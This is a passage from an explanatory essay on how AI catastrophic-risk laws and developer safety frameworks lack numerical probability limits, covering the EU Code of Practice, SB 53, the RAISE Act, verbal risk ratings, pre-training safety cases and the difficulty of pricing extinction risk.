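Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks. They must also set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. But the Code doesn't set a maximum probability, and it lets companies express their estimates in numbers, words or both. One company could therefore set its limit at a one in a million chance of disaster per year, while another could accept any risk it rates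 as "low".

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in damage. This is a severity class like aviation's "catastrophic", but unlike aviation's, it has no maximum probability. California's law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it gives no figure for how likely a material risk is.

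Without a probability, the laws can't distinguish a small risk from a large one numerically. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be almost 10 percent. If each ran a one-in-a-million chance instead, the combined chance would be about one in 100,000. The same definition of a catastrophic risk could apply in both cases.

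A legislature could add a numerical limit, but a limit on total annual damage would be hard to enforce. The \$500 billion estimate of yearly worldwide damage from cybercrime has a 90 percent range of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion, so an extra \$1 billion from AI would be far too small to detect. Losses reported to the FBI are easier to count, but they came to only \$16.6 billion in 2024. California's law avoids part of this problem because it counts property damage from a single incident, which investigators can examine. They would still have to show that an AI model contributed to the damage.

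Anterola and colleagues have tried to turn companies' thresholds into common minimum standards based on expected harm. They consider this feasible for cyberattacks, although their calculation uses illustrative values of their own. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure. For AI systems that automate AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and instead proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its usual trend.

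Another approach is to prohibit some outcomes altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone would consider unacceptable. A ban avoids the argument about how much harm to accept, but a regulator would still have to decide how much doubt to allow, because nobody can show that the probability of a forbidden outcome is exactly zero.

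### Developers' ratings and safety cases

Developers who publish an overall view of their models' risks often express it in words. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change suggests that the risk rose, but readers can't tell whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. They also can't add these ratings to another company's to find the combined risk. A range such as "between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 per year" would convey the uncertainty just as honestly and be much easier to challenge.

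In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a *safety case* before they begin a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Making one before training is useful because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training and testing it. But the developer cannot test the finished model at that stage, so it would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on the controls around the training run.

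A safety case doesn't have to contain a probability. Touzet and colleagues argue that it can't replace a risk model, because a safety case is meant to support a claim of safety, whereas a risk model is meant to cover the ways harm could happen and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compare the results with limits it has already set.

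Touzet and colleagues also want stronger guarantees against the worst outcomes. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with strict requirements for unacceptable events. In aviation, for example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. They concede that developers understand current AI models too poorly to offer comparable guarantees, and they call for research into systems that could be proved safe.

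Extinction is especially hard to include in an estimate of expected harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Expected harm would then be infinite whether the chance was one in ten or one in a billion, so it couldn't help a developer choose the safer of two models. A limit on the probability of such a catastrophe within a stated period avoids this problem, and critics could ask what evidence in a developer's safety case shows that a model meets the limit.
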